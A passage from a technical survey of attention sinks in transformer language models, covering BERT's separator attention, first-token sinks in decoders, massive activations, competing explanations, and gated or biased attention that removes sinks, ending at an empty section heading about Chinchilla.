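Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that the vectors of BERT's separator token are short. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would add to the residual stream. By this measure, the separator contributed little despite its large weights. The more attention it received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words). Frequent words also generally had shorter vectors than rare ones.

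These results support the idea that the heads do almost nothing when they attend to the separator. They don't show how much BERT depends on having a separator to attend to. The gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed, but if a head lost its separator, its attention would move to other tokens, most of which have longer value vectors.

### What happens when a decoder loses its first token

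In a decoder, the main sink is usually the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, introduced the term while they were trying to make chatbots handle very long conversations. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. This failed once the first tokens dropped out of memory. Keeping the first few permanently solved the problem. The table shows perplexity on long books, where lower is better:

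| Model | Recent tokens only | First token also kept | First four also kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Xiao and colleagues describe the failure as a collapse, which is accurate for Llama and MPT. Falcon and Pythia still worked, though their perplexity was 48% and 79% higher, respectively, than when the first four tokens were kept. Decoders of similar size therefore depend on their first tokens to very different degrees.

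The content of these tokens hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5,158 in Llama 2 13B when they kept only recent tokens, and 5.40 when they also kept the first four. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60.

Attention maps suggest why the loss is so damaging. In the first two layers of Llama 2 7B, tokens attend mostly to their recent neighbours, but in all later layers they attend heavily to the first token. Even at the end of a 4,096-token text, the first token often gets more than half of the attention. If it has 80% of the weight and disappears, softmax spreads that 80% over the remaining tokens, making each of their weights five times as large.

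Llama 2 70B shows the same attention pattern and depends on it just as much. Its chat version correctly answered 91.29% of easy science questions given one at a time. When the questions came in a continuous stream, it scored 0.12% if it could attend only to recent tokens and 91.37% if it could also attend to the first four tokens.

### A measure of sinks

To compare models, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, averaged the attention that each token receives from itself and all later tokens. For head $h$, token $k$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the score is

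$$s_h(k)=\frac{A_h(k,k)+A_h(k+1,k)+\dots+A_h(T,k)}{T-k+1}$$

where $A_h(i,k)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $k$. A head counts as having a sink at the first token if $s_h(1)$ is above a threshold, which Gu and colleagues set at 0.3. The sink rate of a model is the share of its heads that pass. Here is the attention map of an invented decoder head:

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 | To token 4 |
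|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1.0 | | | |
| From token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| From token 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
| From token 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Score of the attended token | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The first token's score is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6)/4, or about 0.78, so this head passes. If the model's other three heads score 0.90, 0.45 and 0.12, its sink rate is 75%. With a threshold of 0.8, the sink rate would be 25%.

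The score also depends on the length of the text. In a four-token text, a head that spreads its attention evenly would score (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.52, and would pass even though it doesn't favor the first token. In a 64-token text, the same head would score only 0.07. Gu and colleagues therefore used 64-token texts for all models.

### How common sinks are

They found high sink rates in most of the decoders they tested, even when the input was a random sequence of tokens:

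| Model | Ordinary text, % of heads | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Chat training changed the rate by less than one percentage point in the Llama models but lowered it from 97.5% to 88.3% in Mistral 7B.

The zeros in the last column occur because a model with rotary encoding can't distinguish the first token when all tokens are identical. Every head computes a weighted average of value vectors, and with identical tokens that average is the same whatever the weights are. Every position therefore ends up with exactly the same internal state as the first, and attention spreads over all of them. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each token, so its first token remains distinguishable.

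Even Pythia 14M has sinks. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found that sinks became more common with size only in Pythia. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, did find such a trend in Llama 3.1, using a much stricter threshold of 0.8:

| Model | Heads | Sink rate at 0.8, % | Heads below the threshold, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 45.97 | 550 |
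| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.49 | 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.29 | 3,500 |

The two results are compatible. More than 90% of heads in the Llama models exceed a threshold of 0.3, so that share has little room to increase. A threshold of 0.8 separates heads that place a third of their attention on the first token from those that place nearly all of it there. The trend at 0.8 comes from only three models, which differ in depth and number of heads as well as in parameter count. The share of heads below 0.8 falls with model size, but their number rises more than sixfold.

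Barbero and colleagues also write in their introduction that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to the first token. The figure in their table is the share of heads with a strong sink, which is a different quantity.

Llama 3.1 405B was one of the most capable open models when Meta released it in 2024, so this is unusually direct evidence that a pattern from BERT also appears in a frontier model of that time. However, it uses softmax attention in every layer, and many current models don't. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports sinks in models that mix softmax and linear attention, again most often at the first token. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) rewrites Mamba's updates as an equivalent attention map and finds a similar effect, although Mamba has no softmax attention. In these models, the first token's sink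 score rose with depth. Some developers have also begun to build a substitute for the sink into each attention head. OpenAI did this in its gpt-oss models, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*.

### How a decoder produces a sink

The process begins with a massive activation, an extremely large value in one of a few dimensions of a token's internal representation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, defined it as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one example from Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. For a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden layer were massive. They always appeared in the same two dimensions and stayed nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30 of 32.

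An early feed-forward part creates them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama 2 7B and found that the output in each affected dimension $k$ is roughly

$$F_k(h)\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the token's normalised vector, $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. Because of the square, a token whose vector lies ten times as far along $s$ gets an output 100 times as large. All the affected dimensions share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. The value then stays in the residual stream until one or more layers near the end add a value of similar size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the same process starts in layer 7 of 36.

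Before each attention part, the model normalises the token's vector, which means dividing it by its length and multiplying it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This almost erases whatever the vector contained besides the massive values. Here is an invented example with four dimensions:

| Token | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| "The", in first position | (2000, −1200, 1, 0.5) | (1.715, −1.029, 0.001, 0.000) |
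| "Dogs", in first position | (2000, −1200, −3, 2) | (1.715, −1.029, −0.003, 0.002) |
| An ordinary token | (1, −0.5, 2, 1) | (0.8, −0.4, 1.6, 0.8) |

The attention heads receive almost the same vector whichever word comes first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that after this step the first token's representation points in nearly the same direction for all inputs, and that sinks appear only in later layers.

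Each head turns this constant vector into a constant key and a constant value. Gu and colleagues measured both in Llama 3 8B. The first token's key was shorter than other keys, which by itself would lower its attention score. But it pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries of most other tokens, which more than made up for its length. The first token's value vector was also much shorter than the others.

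The next table applies these steps to an invented head at the last token of a ten-token text. The head's query vector has length 10, and $\sqrt{d}$ is 8.

| | First token | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Length of key | 4 | 10 |
| Cosine of the angle between key and query | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Score (product of both lengths and the cosine) | 24 | −10 |
| Score divided by 8 | 3 | −1.25 |
| Exponential | 20.09 | 0.29 |
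| Attention weight | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Length of value | 0.2 | 5 |
| Weight times length of value | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The first token gets 89% of the attention but adds a vector of length 0.18. The other nine tokens together add at most 0.57, so the output's length is at most 0.75. Without the first token, each of the others would have a weight of 1/9, and the output could be as long as 5, almost seven times the original maximum. A token that contributes almost nothing can therefore still be essential, because its main effect is to keep the other tokens' contributions small.

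### A small constant, and possibly more

The head's output is not exactly zero. When Sun, Chen and colleagues isolated the sink tokens' contribution in Llama 2 7B, they found almost the same vector at every position and for very different texts. They compare it to a bias, a fixed value that a network adds regardless of its input.

They tested this by changing the massive activations in the layer where they first appear:

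| Intervention | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | Accuracy, % | Llama 2 13B, perplexity | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Set to their average over many texts | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Setting the same number of typical activations to zero had no effect. Comparing the last two rows shows that the models need the massive values to be present but don't use the small differences in these values between texts.

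It is less clear how much of the attention to the first token depends on the massive activation. In Llama 3.2 1B, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) prevented the activation from forming by changing a single number at the input of the feed-forward part that produces it. In the next layer, the first token's share of attention fell from 89% to about 46%. Some of the remaining attention is there because every token can attend to the first one, but other causes may also contribute.

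Some researchers doubt that sinks are inert. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites an analysis that found structured, global information in the sink. In a decoder with an ordinary causal mask, a fixed start-of-text token attends only to itself, so its internal state is the same for every input and can't carry information about the current one. A sink later in the sequence could carry such information, because it can attend to everything before it.

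### BERT and decoders compared

| | BERT-base | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Main sink | The separator | Usually the first token |
| Other sinks | The classification token, periods and commas | In some models, punctuation, line breaks and words such as "and" or "of" |
| Layers | Over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of 12 | From layer 3 of 32 onwards in Llama 2 7B |
| Does the sink depend on the text's meaning? | Hardly, since every input contains separators | Hardly, since line breaks or random tokens also work |
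| Value vectors of the sink | Short | Short |
| Evidence from interventions | Small gradients, but damage when outliers are removed | Mild to severe damage when the first token is removed |

Attention sinks appear in decoders as well as in BERT, and the explanation that a head does almost nothing when it attends to the sink holds for both. In each case, the evidence includes the sink's short value vectors as well as the attention maps.

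In decoders the main sink is the first token rather than a separator, as we would expect from the causal mask. Every position in BERT can attend to the separators, but in a decoder the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. A search for a sink at a separator near the end of a decoder's input would therefore miss most of the effect. The preference for uninformative tokens carries over better from BERT to decoders. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, massive activations occur only at the first token in GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B. Llama 2 7B also has them at the first period or line break, and Llama 2 70B and Mixtral have them at several kinds of punctuation and function words.

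The relative depth also differs. Attention to the separator becomes high in BERT's fifth layer, about 40% of the way through the network. In decoders, the massive activation appears earlier, about 6% of the way through Llama 2 7B and about 19% through Qwen3 8B.

BERT has activations similar to massive activations, but it is uncertain whether they work in the same way. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, recorded unusually large values in layers 10 and 11 of a BERT-base model fine-tuned on a reasoning task. More than 97% of them occurred at separators, periods and commas. *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021) found that a few dimensions with such values determine whether a head in layer 11 attends to the separator. However, attention to the separator is already high several layers earlier. BERT also normalises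 a token's vector after each addition to the residual stream, whereas Llama normalises only the copy it passes to the next attention or feed-forward layer. A huge value therefore can't simply stay in BERT's residual stream for most of the network, as it does in Llama.

The intervention experiments on BERT and Llama are not comparable, although this is where the two models seem to differ most. Clark and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effect of a tiny change in one attention weight to BERT's sink and found almost none, while Xiao and colleagues removed Llama's sink entirely and the model stopped working. The gradients would probably also be small in Llama, because its sink has short value vectors. Bondarenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the outliers from BERT and similar models seriously damaged their performance. The closest equivalent to Xiao and colleagues'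 test would be to block all attention to the separator in BERT and let softmax redistribute it.

In decoders, the damage also depends on training. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters and tested them without the start-of-text token. In models trained with this token always first, the sink rate fell from 90.84% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. In models trained without a fixed first token, the sink formed at whatever token came first, and the loss hardly changed.

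### Dormant heads

A head that gives most of its attention to a sink is dormant, at least on the text it is processing. By the measure in the Llama 3.1 comparison, more than three quarters of the heads in the 405B model were mostly dormant on Barbero and colleagues' prompts. The middle layers had the most active heads.

The measure can't distinguish a head that gives 80% of its attention to the first token every time from one that gives all of it at four tokens out of five and none at the fifth, because both average 0.8. Gemma 7B's apostrophe head is a clear example of the second kind. It attends to the start token by default. Barbero and colleagues measured its value vectors on a sample text and found that the start token had the shortest and the apostrophe the longest. The head therefore adds very little most of the time and a lot after an apostrophe. BERT's direct-object head is similar,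 with the separator as its default.

Bondarenko and colleagues saw full and partial dormancy in a single BERT head. On some texts, the head put almost all its attention on separators and punctuation, so its output was close to zero. On others, it moved some of that attention to ordinary words and so updated only some of the tokens.

Dormant heads may therefore still be useful. The strongest induction head in Gemma 2 2B, for example, is mostly inactive on ordinary text. Dormancy may partly explain why Bansal and colleagues could remove most of OPT-66B's heads with little loss in performance, but they didn't check whether those heads were attending to a sink.

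This affects which texts researchers should use. Ablating a head on texts that never activate it will have almost no effect, so researchers may conclude that the head has no function. This mistake is easy to make in a model where most heads are dormant at any given time. For example, testing Gemma's apostrophe head on texts without apostrophes could lead to it.

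## Why attention sinks form and when they disappear

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for attention sinks. Sinks may give idle heads somewhere to put their attention, limit how much tokens mix in deep models, or be one of several ways in which transformers use very large values to rescale everything else. More than one explanation could be true, but they differ on what should make a sink disappear, and recent changes to the design of attention layers provide a way to test them.

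### An idle head has to attend to something

Clark and colleagues' explanation for BERT's attention to the separator is that an idle head needs a token to put its attention on, because its weights must sum to 1. Su, Zhang and colleagues' survey of more than 200 studies, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), reports that this explanation is also widely discussed for decoders.

The softmax formula shows what a head gains from a sink. Let $\alpha_0$ be the weight on the sink, $v_0$ the sink's value vector and $o'$ the output the head would have if the sink were absent. The actual output is

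$$o=(1-\alpha_0)\,o'+\alpha_0\,v_0$$

and since $v_0$ is close to zero, the sink in effect multiplies the head's output by $1-\alpha_0$. With 95% of the weight on the sink, the head adds a twentieth of what it would otherwise add. Each token's query sets its own $\alpha_0$, so the same head can be active at one token and idle at the next.

If this explanation is right, strong sinks should be rare in models whose attention weights don't have to sum to 1. The evidence from models without softmax is mixed. Some studies found no sinks in Mamba, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* reports a similar effect there.

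The constraint also isn't enough to cause sinks, because some softmax models have hardly any. Barbero and colleagues trained decoders with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on much longer texts had many. All reached similar validation losses.

### Limiting how much tokens mix

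Barbero and colleagues explain this result by what they call over-mixing. After many layers of attention, the tokens' vectors can become so similar that the model can no longer tell the tokens apart.

To measure mixing, they ask how much the final vector of token $j$ changes if the input vector of token $i$ changes slightly. They prove an upper limit:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{routes}}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

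Here $L$ is the number of layers, $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change, and each $\bar\alpha$ combines the attention weights of all heads in a layer with the residual connection. The sum runs over every route from token $i$ to token $j$ through the tokens in between. Ignoring the residual connection, a route through three layers with a weight of 0.5 in each contributes 0.125. If a sink absorbs 80% of the attention in each layer, those weights fall to 0.1 and the route contributes 0.001.

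Longer texts and deeper models have more routes along which a change can spread, so they should need stronger sinks. The experiment with text lengths fits this prediction, as does the rise in strong sinks from Llama 3.1 8B to 405B. But the formula gives only an upper limit on how far a change can spread. To test their explanation more directly, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change affected the vectors of other tokens much more when the start-of-text token was removed. This supports their explanation, though removing a token that the model relies on may also disrupt the model in other ways.

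Heads can prevent over-mixing by not moving information between tokens. They can do this with a sink or by having every token attend only to itself. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) reports that tokens give at least 40% of their attention to themselves in 9.5% of the heads in Gemma 7B, 6% in GPT-2 medium and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B.

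They argue that sinks are more common because they are easier to learn. To produce a sink, a head only has to recognise the first token. To make every token attend to itself, it has to distinguish each token from all the others. In a simplified case with $n$ unrelated token vectors, the penalty that training places on large query and key weights grows with $\sqrt{n}$ for a sink and with $n$ when every token attends to itself. With 100 tokens, the second penalty is ten times as large.

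Súkeník and colleagues also tested whether dense attention makes tokens more alike, since the other parts of a layer could counteract this effect. When they replaced the heads' attention with uniform attention in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B, the tokens' vectors generally became more similar.

### Sinks as a way to rescale

The third explanation, argued in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), is that models use sink tokens and massive activations to control scale. Softmax and the normalisation of token vectors both divide by a total, so one very large entry makes all the others smaller. A sink token shrinks the attention weights of the other tokens, and a massive activation shrinks the other dimensions of its token's vector. The model then suppresses the large entry itself, through short value vectors at sink tokens and small normalisation weights in the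 massive dimensions.

The main evidence is that removing the normalisation steps eliminates the outliers but makes the model worse or less stable, whereas giving the model another way to rescale reduces the outliers without these problems. For attention, this account describes the same arithmetic as the factor $1-\alpha_0$ above, so it is hard to distinguish from the idea of an idle head. The stronger claim that massive activations cause sinks is easier to test, and the gating experiments described below count against it.

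### A proof that some tasks require a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention can't solve a certain type of task without a sink. The task imitates heads that stay idle until something activates them, such as Gemma's apostrophe head and a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but on Wikipedia text attends to the first token.

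Each sequence consists of a start token, one trigger and otherwise ordinary tokens. Three numbers in each token's vector mark which type it is, and the rest are random content, which is zero for the start token. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not the start token. Everywhere else it has to output zero. Here is an example with two content numbers per token:

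| Position | Token | Content | Correct output (content part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | ordinary | (2, 4) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | ordinary | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | trigger | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| 5 | ordinary | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |

The main theorem concerns a single attention layer with one head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model whose worst-case error is at most $\eta$ satisfies

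$$\alpha_{i,1}\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{at every position } i \text{ except the trigger}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. So as the error approaches zero, almost all attention outside the trigger has to go to the start token.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that however small the error becomes, tokens that should output zero still put a fixed share of their attention on an ordinary token $z$. Ran-Milo first shortens the sequence to a few tokens. This can't reduce the weight on $z$, because softmax divides the attention among fewer tokens. In these short sequences, no other token can cancel the contribution of $z$, so the value and output matrices must map $z$ almost to zero.

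The same must hold for a whole range of ordinary tokens. They include two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ clearly in one content number and agree in all others. When each is placed between a start token and the same trigger, the two correct outputs differ by half the difference between $z$ and $z'$. But the model maps both tokens almost to zero, so its two outputs can differ only by a multiple of one fixed vector computed from the trigger. With at least two content numbers, Ran-Milo can choose $z$ and $z'$ so that their difference doesn't lie along that vector, and then the model can't get both outputs right.

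To show that softmax causes the sink and the task doesn't, Ran-Milo constructs a head that uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to 1. This head solves the task perfectly with no attention to the start token. In small trained models, sinks developed in softmax heads but not in ReLU heads.

The theorem is much narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It applies to a model with no feed-forward layers. It requires the error to be small but gives no threshold, so a model that does the task imperfectly might manage with a weaker sink. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, at least one head put almost no attention on the start token. The theorem also doesn't establish how many heads in a real language model perform this kind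 of task, so it doesn't explain why most heads in Llama 3.1 405B have a strong sink.

Súkeník and colleagues object to one of the proof's assumptions. The proof moves tokens to the beginning of the sequence, so any two vectors that occur together later in a text must also be able to occur at positions 2 and 3. This fails if the vectors contain information about their position, as they do in GPT-2. Their own version allows for positional information, but assumes instead that the start token's value is zero and that the head has to preserve all the content of its inputs for later copying. An idle token then can't attend to itself or let other tokens' values cancel out, because later tokens may need those values, so it has to attend to the start token. They also require all token vectors either to point broadly the same way or to be independent of each other. The start token's vector doesn't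 have to point the same way as the others, because its value is zero.

### GPT-2's sink circuit

A proof that a sink must exist doesn't show how a model builds it. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Each head in this model adds a fixed vector, the query bias $b$, to every query. The score of token $j$ therefore contains the term

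$$\Delta_j=b^\top W_K\,x_j$$

which is the same whichever token is attending. If $\Delta_1$ is large, every token favours the first one.

The first token receives a large attention score because its key points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the token's position vector into massive activations in three dimensions. The key matrices in later layers are sensitive to these dimensions and produce a key in that direction.

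Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. They measured the attention from the second half of each text to the first token, which would be about 3% if attention were spread evenly.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token, % |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3 |
| First token's word vector set to zero | 56.1 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 1.7 |
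| Processed position signals of the first two tokens swapped | 3.5 |
| The same swap with the unprocessed position vectors | 55.7 |
| Query biases set to zero | 25.1 |
| Key weights for the three massive dimensions set to zero | 36.7 |
| Key weights for three random dimensions set to zero | 56.3 |

The sink depends on the first token's position, not on which word is there. The two swaps show that later layers respond to the position signal only after the feed-forward part has processed it. But over 40% of the attention remained without the query biases, so the circuit does not fully explain the sink even in this model.

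Ran-Milo and colleagues don't expect to find the same circuit elsewhere. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias. Other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward parts and in transformers without position encoding, so no single part of GPT-2's circuit is necessary for a sink to form. Ran-Milo and colleagues add that the mechanism could also change with model size. In Trott's terms, the sinks of GPT-2 and Llama may correspond functionally but not relationally. A method that removes the sink from GPT-2 by changing its query biases would do nothing in a model without query biases.

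### Adding a gate to each head

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a model with a separate off switch shouldn't need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this in decoders with up to 15 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output $Y$ by a gate that depends on the current token's vector $X$:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

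Here $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ keeps every gate value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate value near 0 brings the matching output entry close to 0, even though the attention weights still sum to 1.

Several versions of a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model were trained on 400 billion tokens each. The third column of the table below gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

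| Gate | Attention to the first token, % | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate value for each output dimension of each head | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 7.3 | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same values for all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 |
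| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 |

The sink almost disappears in the second and third rows, the only ones where the gate can switch off one head at one token and leave the other heads on. A gate shared by all heads can't do this, and neither can a gate on the value vectors, because it depends on the token receiving attention rather than the one attending. When the gate can't go below 0.5, the sink stays almost as strong as without a gate. This pattern is the best evidence from language models of a realistic size for the idle-head explanation. It doesn't rule out the over-mixing explanation, since a closed gate also stops a head from mixing tokens.

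The gate on the value vectors reduced the largest activations by 88%, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations. They write that this gate doesn't reduce attention to the first token, but in their measurements that attention fell by more than a third, so massive activations may still strengthen a sink.

The best gate removed the sink and raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. It also lowered perplexity more than adding a similar number of parameters as extra query heads, which reached only 5.953. Most of the improvement probably doesn't come from removing the sink, because the gate shared by all heads achieved 85% of the best gate's reduction in perplexity and still left a clear sink. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the non-linear step that a gate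 adds between the value and output matrices.

Models with and without the gate differed most clearly on long texts. At 32,000 tokens, two 1.7-billion-parameter models scored about the same on a long-text test, 79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without. After Qiu and colleagues extended the rotary encoding to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest that an attention pattern built around a sink adapts badly to this change, but they did not test this directly.

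Bondarenko and colleagues had already used a gate in BERT, an encoder, to reduce both the extreme concentration of attention and the outliers. Gating therefore weakens the sink in both encoders and decoders, which suggests that the two kinds of sink have a similar cause.

### A learned term in the softmax

Another option is to change the softmax itself. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head in these two open models has a learned bias in the denominator. With $s_{ij}$ for the score of token $j$ and $b_h$ for the bias of head $h$, we can write the weights as

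$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h}+\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The bias acts like a sink with a value of exactly zero and no position in the text. Suppose the bias is 3 and four tokens are visible, all with a score of 0. Together the tokens get 4/(e³ + 4), or 17% of the weight, and the other 83% goes to the bias, which adds nothing to the head's output. If one token's score rises to 6, that token gets 95% of the weight, so the head becomes active.

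Ran-Milo's proof extends to any attention mechanism whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that extra tokens never increase an existing weight. The learned bias breaks the first condition because it lets the total approach zero. The bias also suits these models because half of their layers can attend only to the latest 128 tokens, so later in a text those layers couldn't use the first token as a sink.

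OpenAI doesn't report how much attention the first token receives in gpt-oss, or how a version without the bias would perform. We therefore don't know how much the trained models use the bias.

Alibaba's released model Qwen3-Next uses the gate from Qiu and colleagues' study, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026). The paper also examines the gate in a Qwen model with 1 billion parameters. Many tokens that attend to the same sink receive a similar update, which creates a shared pattern across the text. In absolute terms, the gate shrank patterns closely related to the sink and unrelated ones about equally, to less than 5% of their original strength. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for the overall scale of each dimension, the sink-related patterns kept 74% of their strength and the others kept 94.5%. So the gate mostly weakens everything a head writes,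 with a smaller additional effect on sink-related patterns.

### Sinks that look alike

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that a sink can also send a substantial vector to every token that attends to it, which they call a broadcast. A broadcast can produce the same vertical stripe in an attention map as a sink that lets a head do nothing, the only kind considered in the results above.

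The two can be told apart by their value vectors. If a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on a sink and its output is no longer than $\delta$, the sink's value $v_s$ must satisfy

$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With 99% of the attention on the sink, an output of at most 0.1 and a longest value of 5, the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.15. In a broadcast, the sink's value is about as long as any other, and all the tokens receive nearly the same update.

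Fesser and colleagues found both types in DINOv2, a vision transformer that processes patches of an image instead of words. Sinks with short values were mostly in the early and middle layers, and broadcasts in the deeper ones. Setting the sink's value to zero changed little for the first type but a lot for broadcasts. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with the one from a different image, however, had a fairly small effect. The broadcast is therefore mostly the same for every image, similar to the nearly fixed vector that the sink adds in Llama 2 7B.

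They then trained vision models with and without Qiu and colleagues' gate. The gate eliminated do-nothing sinks, which fell from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. When they also added a separate pathway for sharing information across the whole image, broadcast sinks fell to 0.53.

We don't know whether this happens in language models. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so any patch can collect information from the whole image and pass it on. In a decoder, the first token can't attend to later ones, so only a sink at a later token could pass on information about the text. Qiu and colleagues reported attention to the first token, which would miss a broadcast from a later one, but they mention that attention to individual tokens within the text became stronger in the last layer of their gated model.

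### Small design changes and large changes in size

The details of a model's attention layers indicate whether it has sinks much better than its size does. Sinks are present in both Pythia 14M and Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 29,000 times as many parameters. But a version of Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter model with one gate value per head gave the first token only 7.3% of attention, down from 46.7% without the gates, which added just 1.6 million parameters (about 0.01%). Outsiders who don't know these details can't assume that a closed frontier model has sinks just because the Llama models do.

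Without attention sinks, heads may be dormant about as often as before, with gates suppressing their output instead. In Qiu and colleagues' best model, the average gate value was 0.116, so the gates suppress most of what the heads compute. A researcher who used the sink rate to count dormant heads in that model would wrongly conclude that nearly all of them were active.

Gating also affects searches for other kinds of heads. In BERT, attention to the separator makes it easy to see when the direct-object head is idle. With a gate, an idle head could attend to any word without affecting the output. Syntax-head and induction-head scores based only on attention maps would still count that attention, so in gated models researchers would need to weight each head's attention by its gate values.

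## What has been examined inside the largest models

Small design changes can remove a pattern as widespread as the attention sink, so the safest evidence about a large model comes from measurements on that model. For most kinds of head, such measurements stop well short of the frontier. These are the largest open models in the studies described so far:

| Finding | Largest model in which researchers measured it | Largest model in which they disabled it |
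|---|---|---|
| Syntax heads | Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B | the same two |
| Previous-token heads | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | the same two |
| Induction heads | OPT-66B | InternLM2-20B |
| Function vector heads | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 7B |
| Attention sinks | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 2 70B |

No model in the table's last column has more than 70 billion parameters, about one thirty-fourth as many as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. All the models in the table use softmax attention in every layer, and none is a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but the study of its grammar compared sentence vectors and did not examine attention heads.

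Developers can inspect the weights of their own closed models. Google DeepMind published a study of attention heads in its Chinchilla model in 2023, and Anthropic has published several studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How Chinchilla picks a letter

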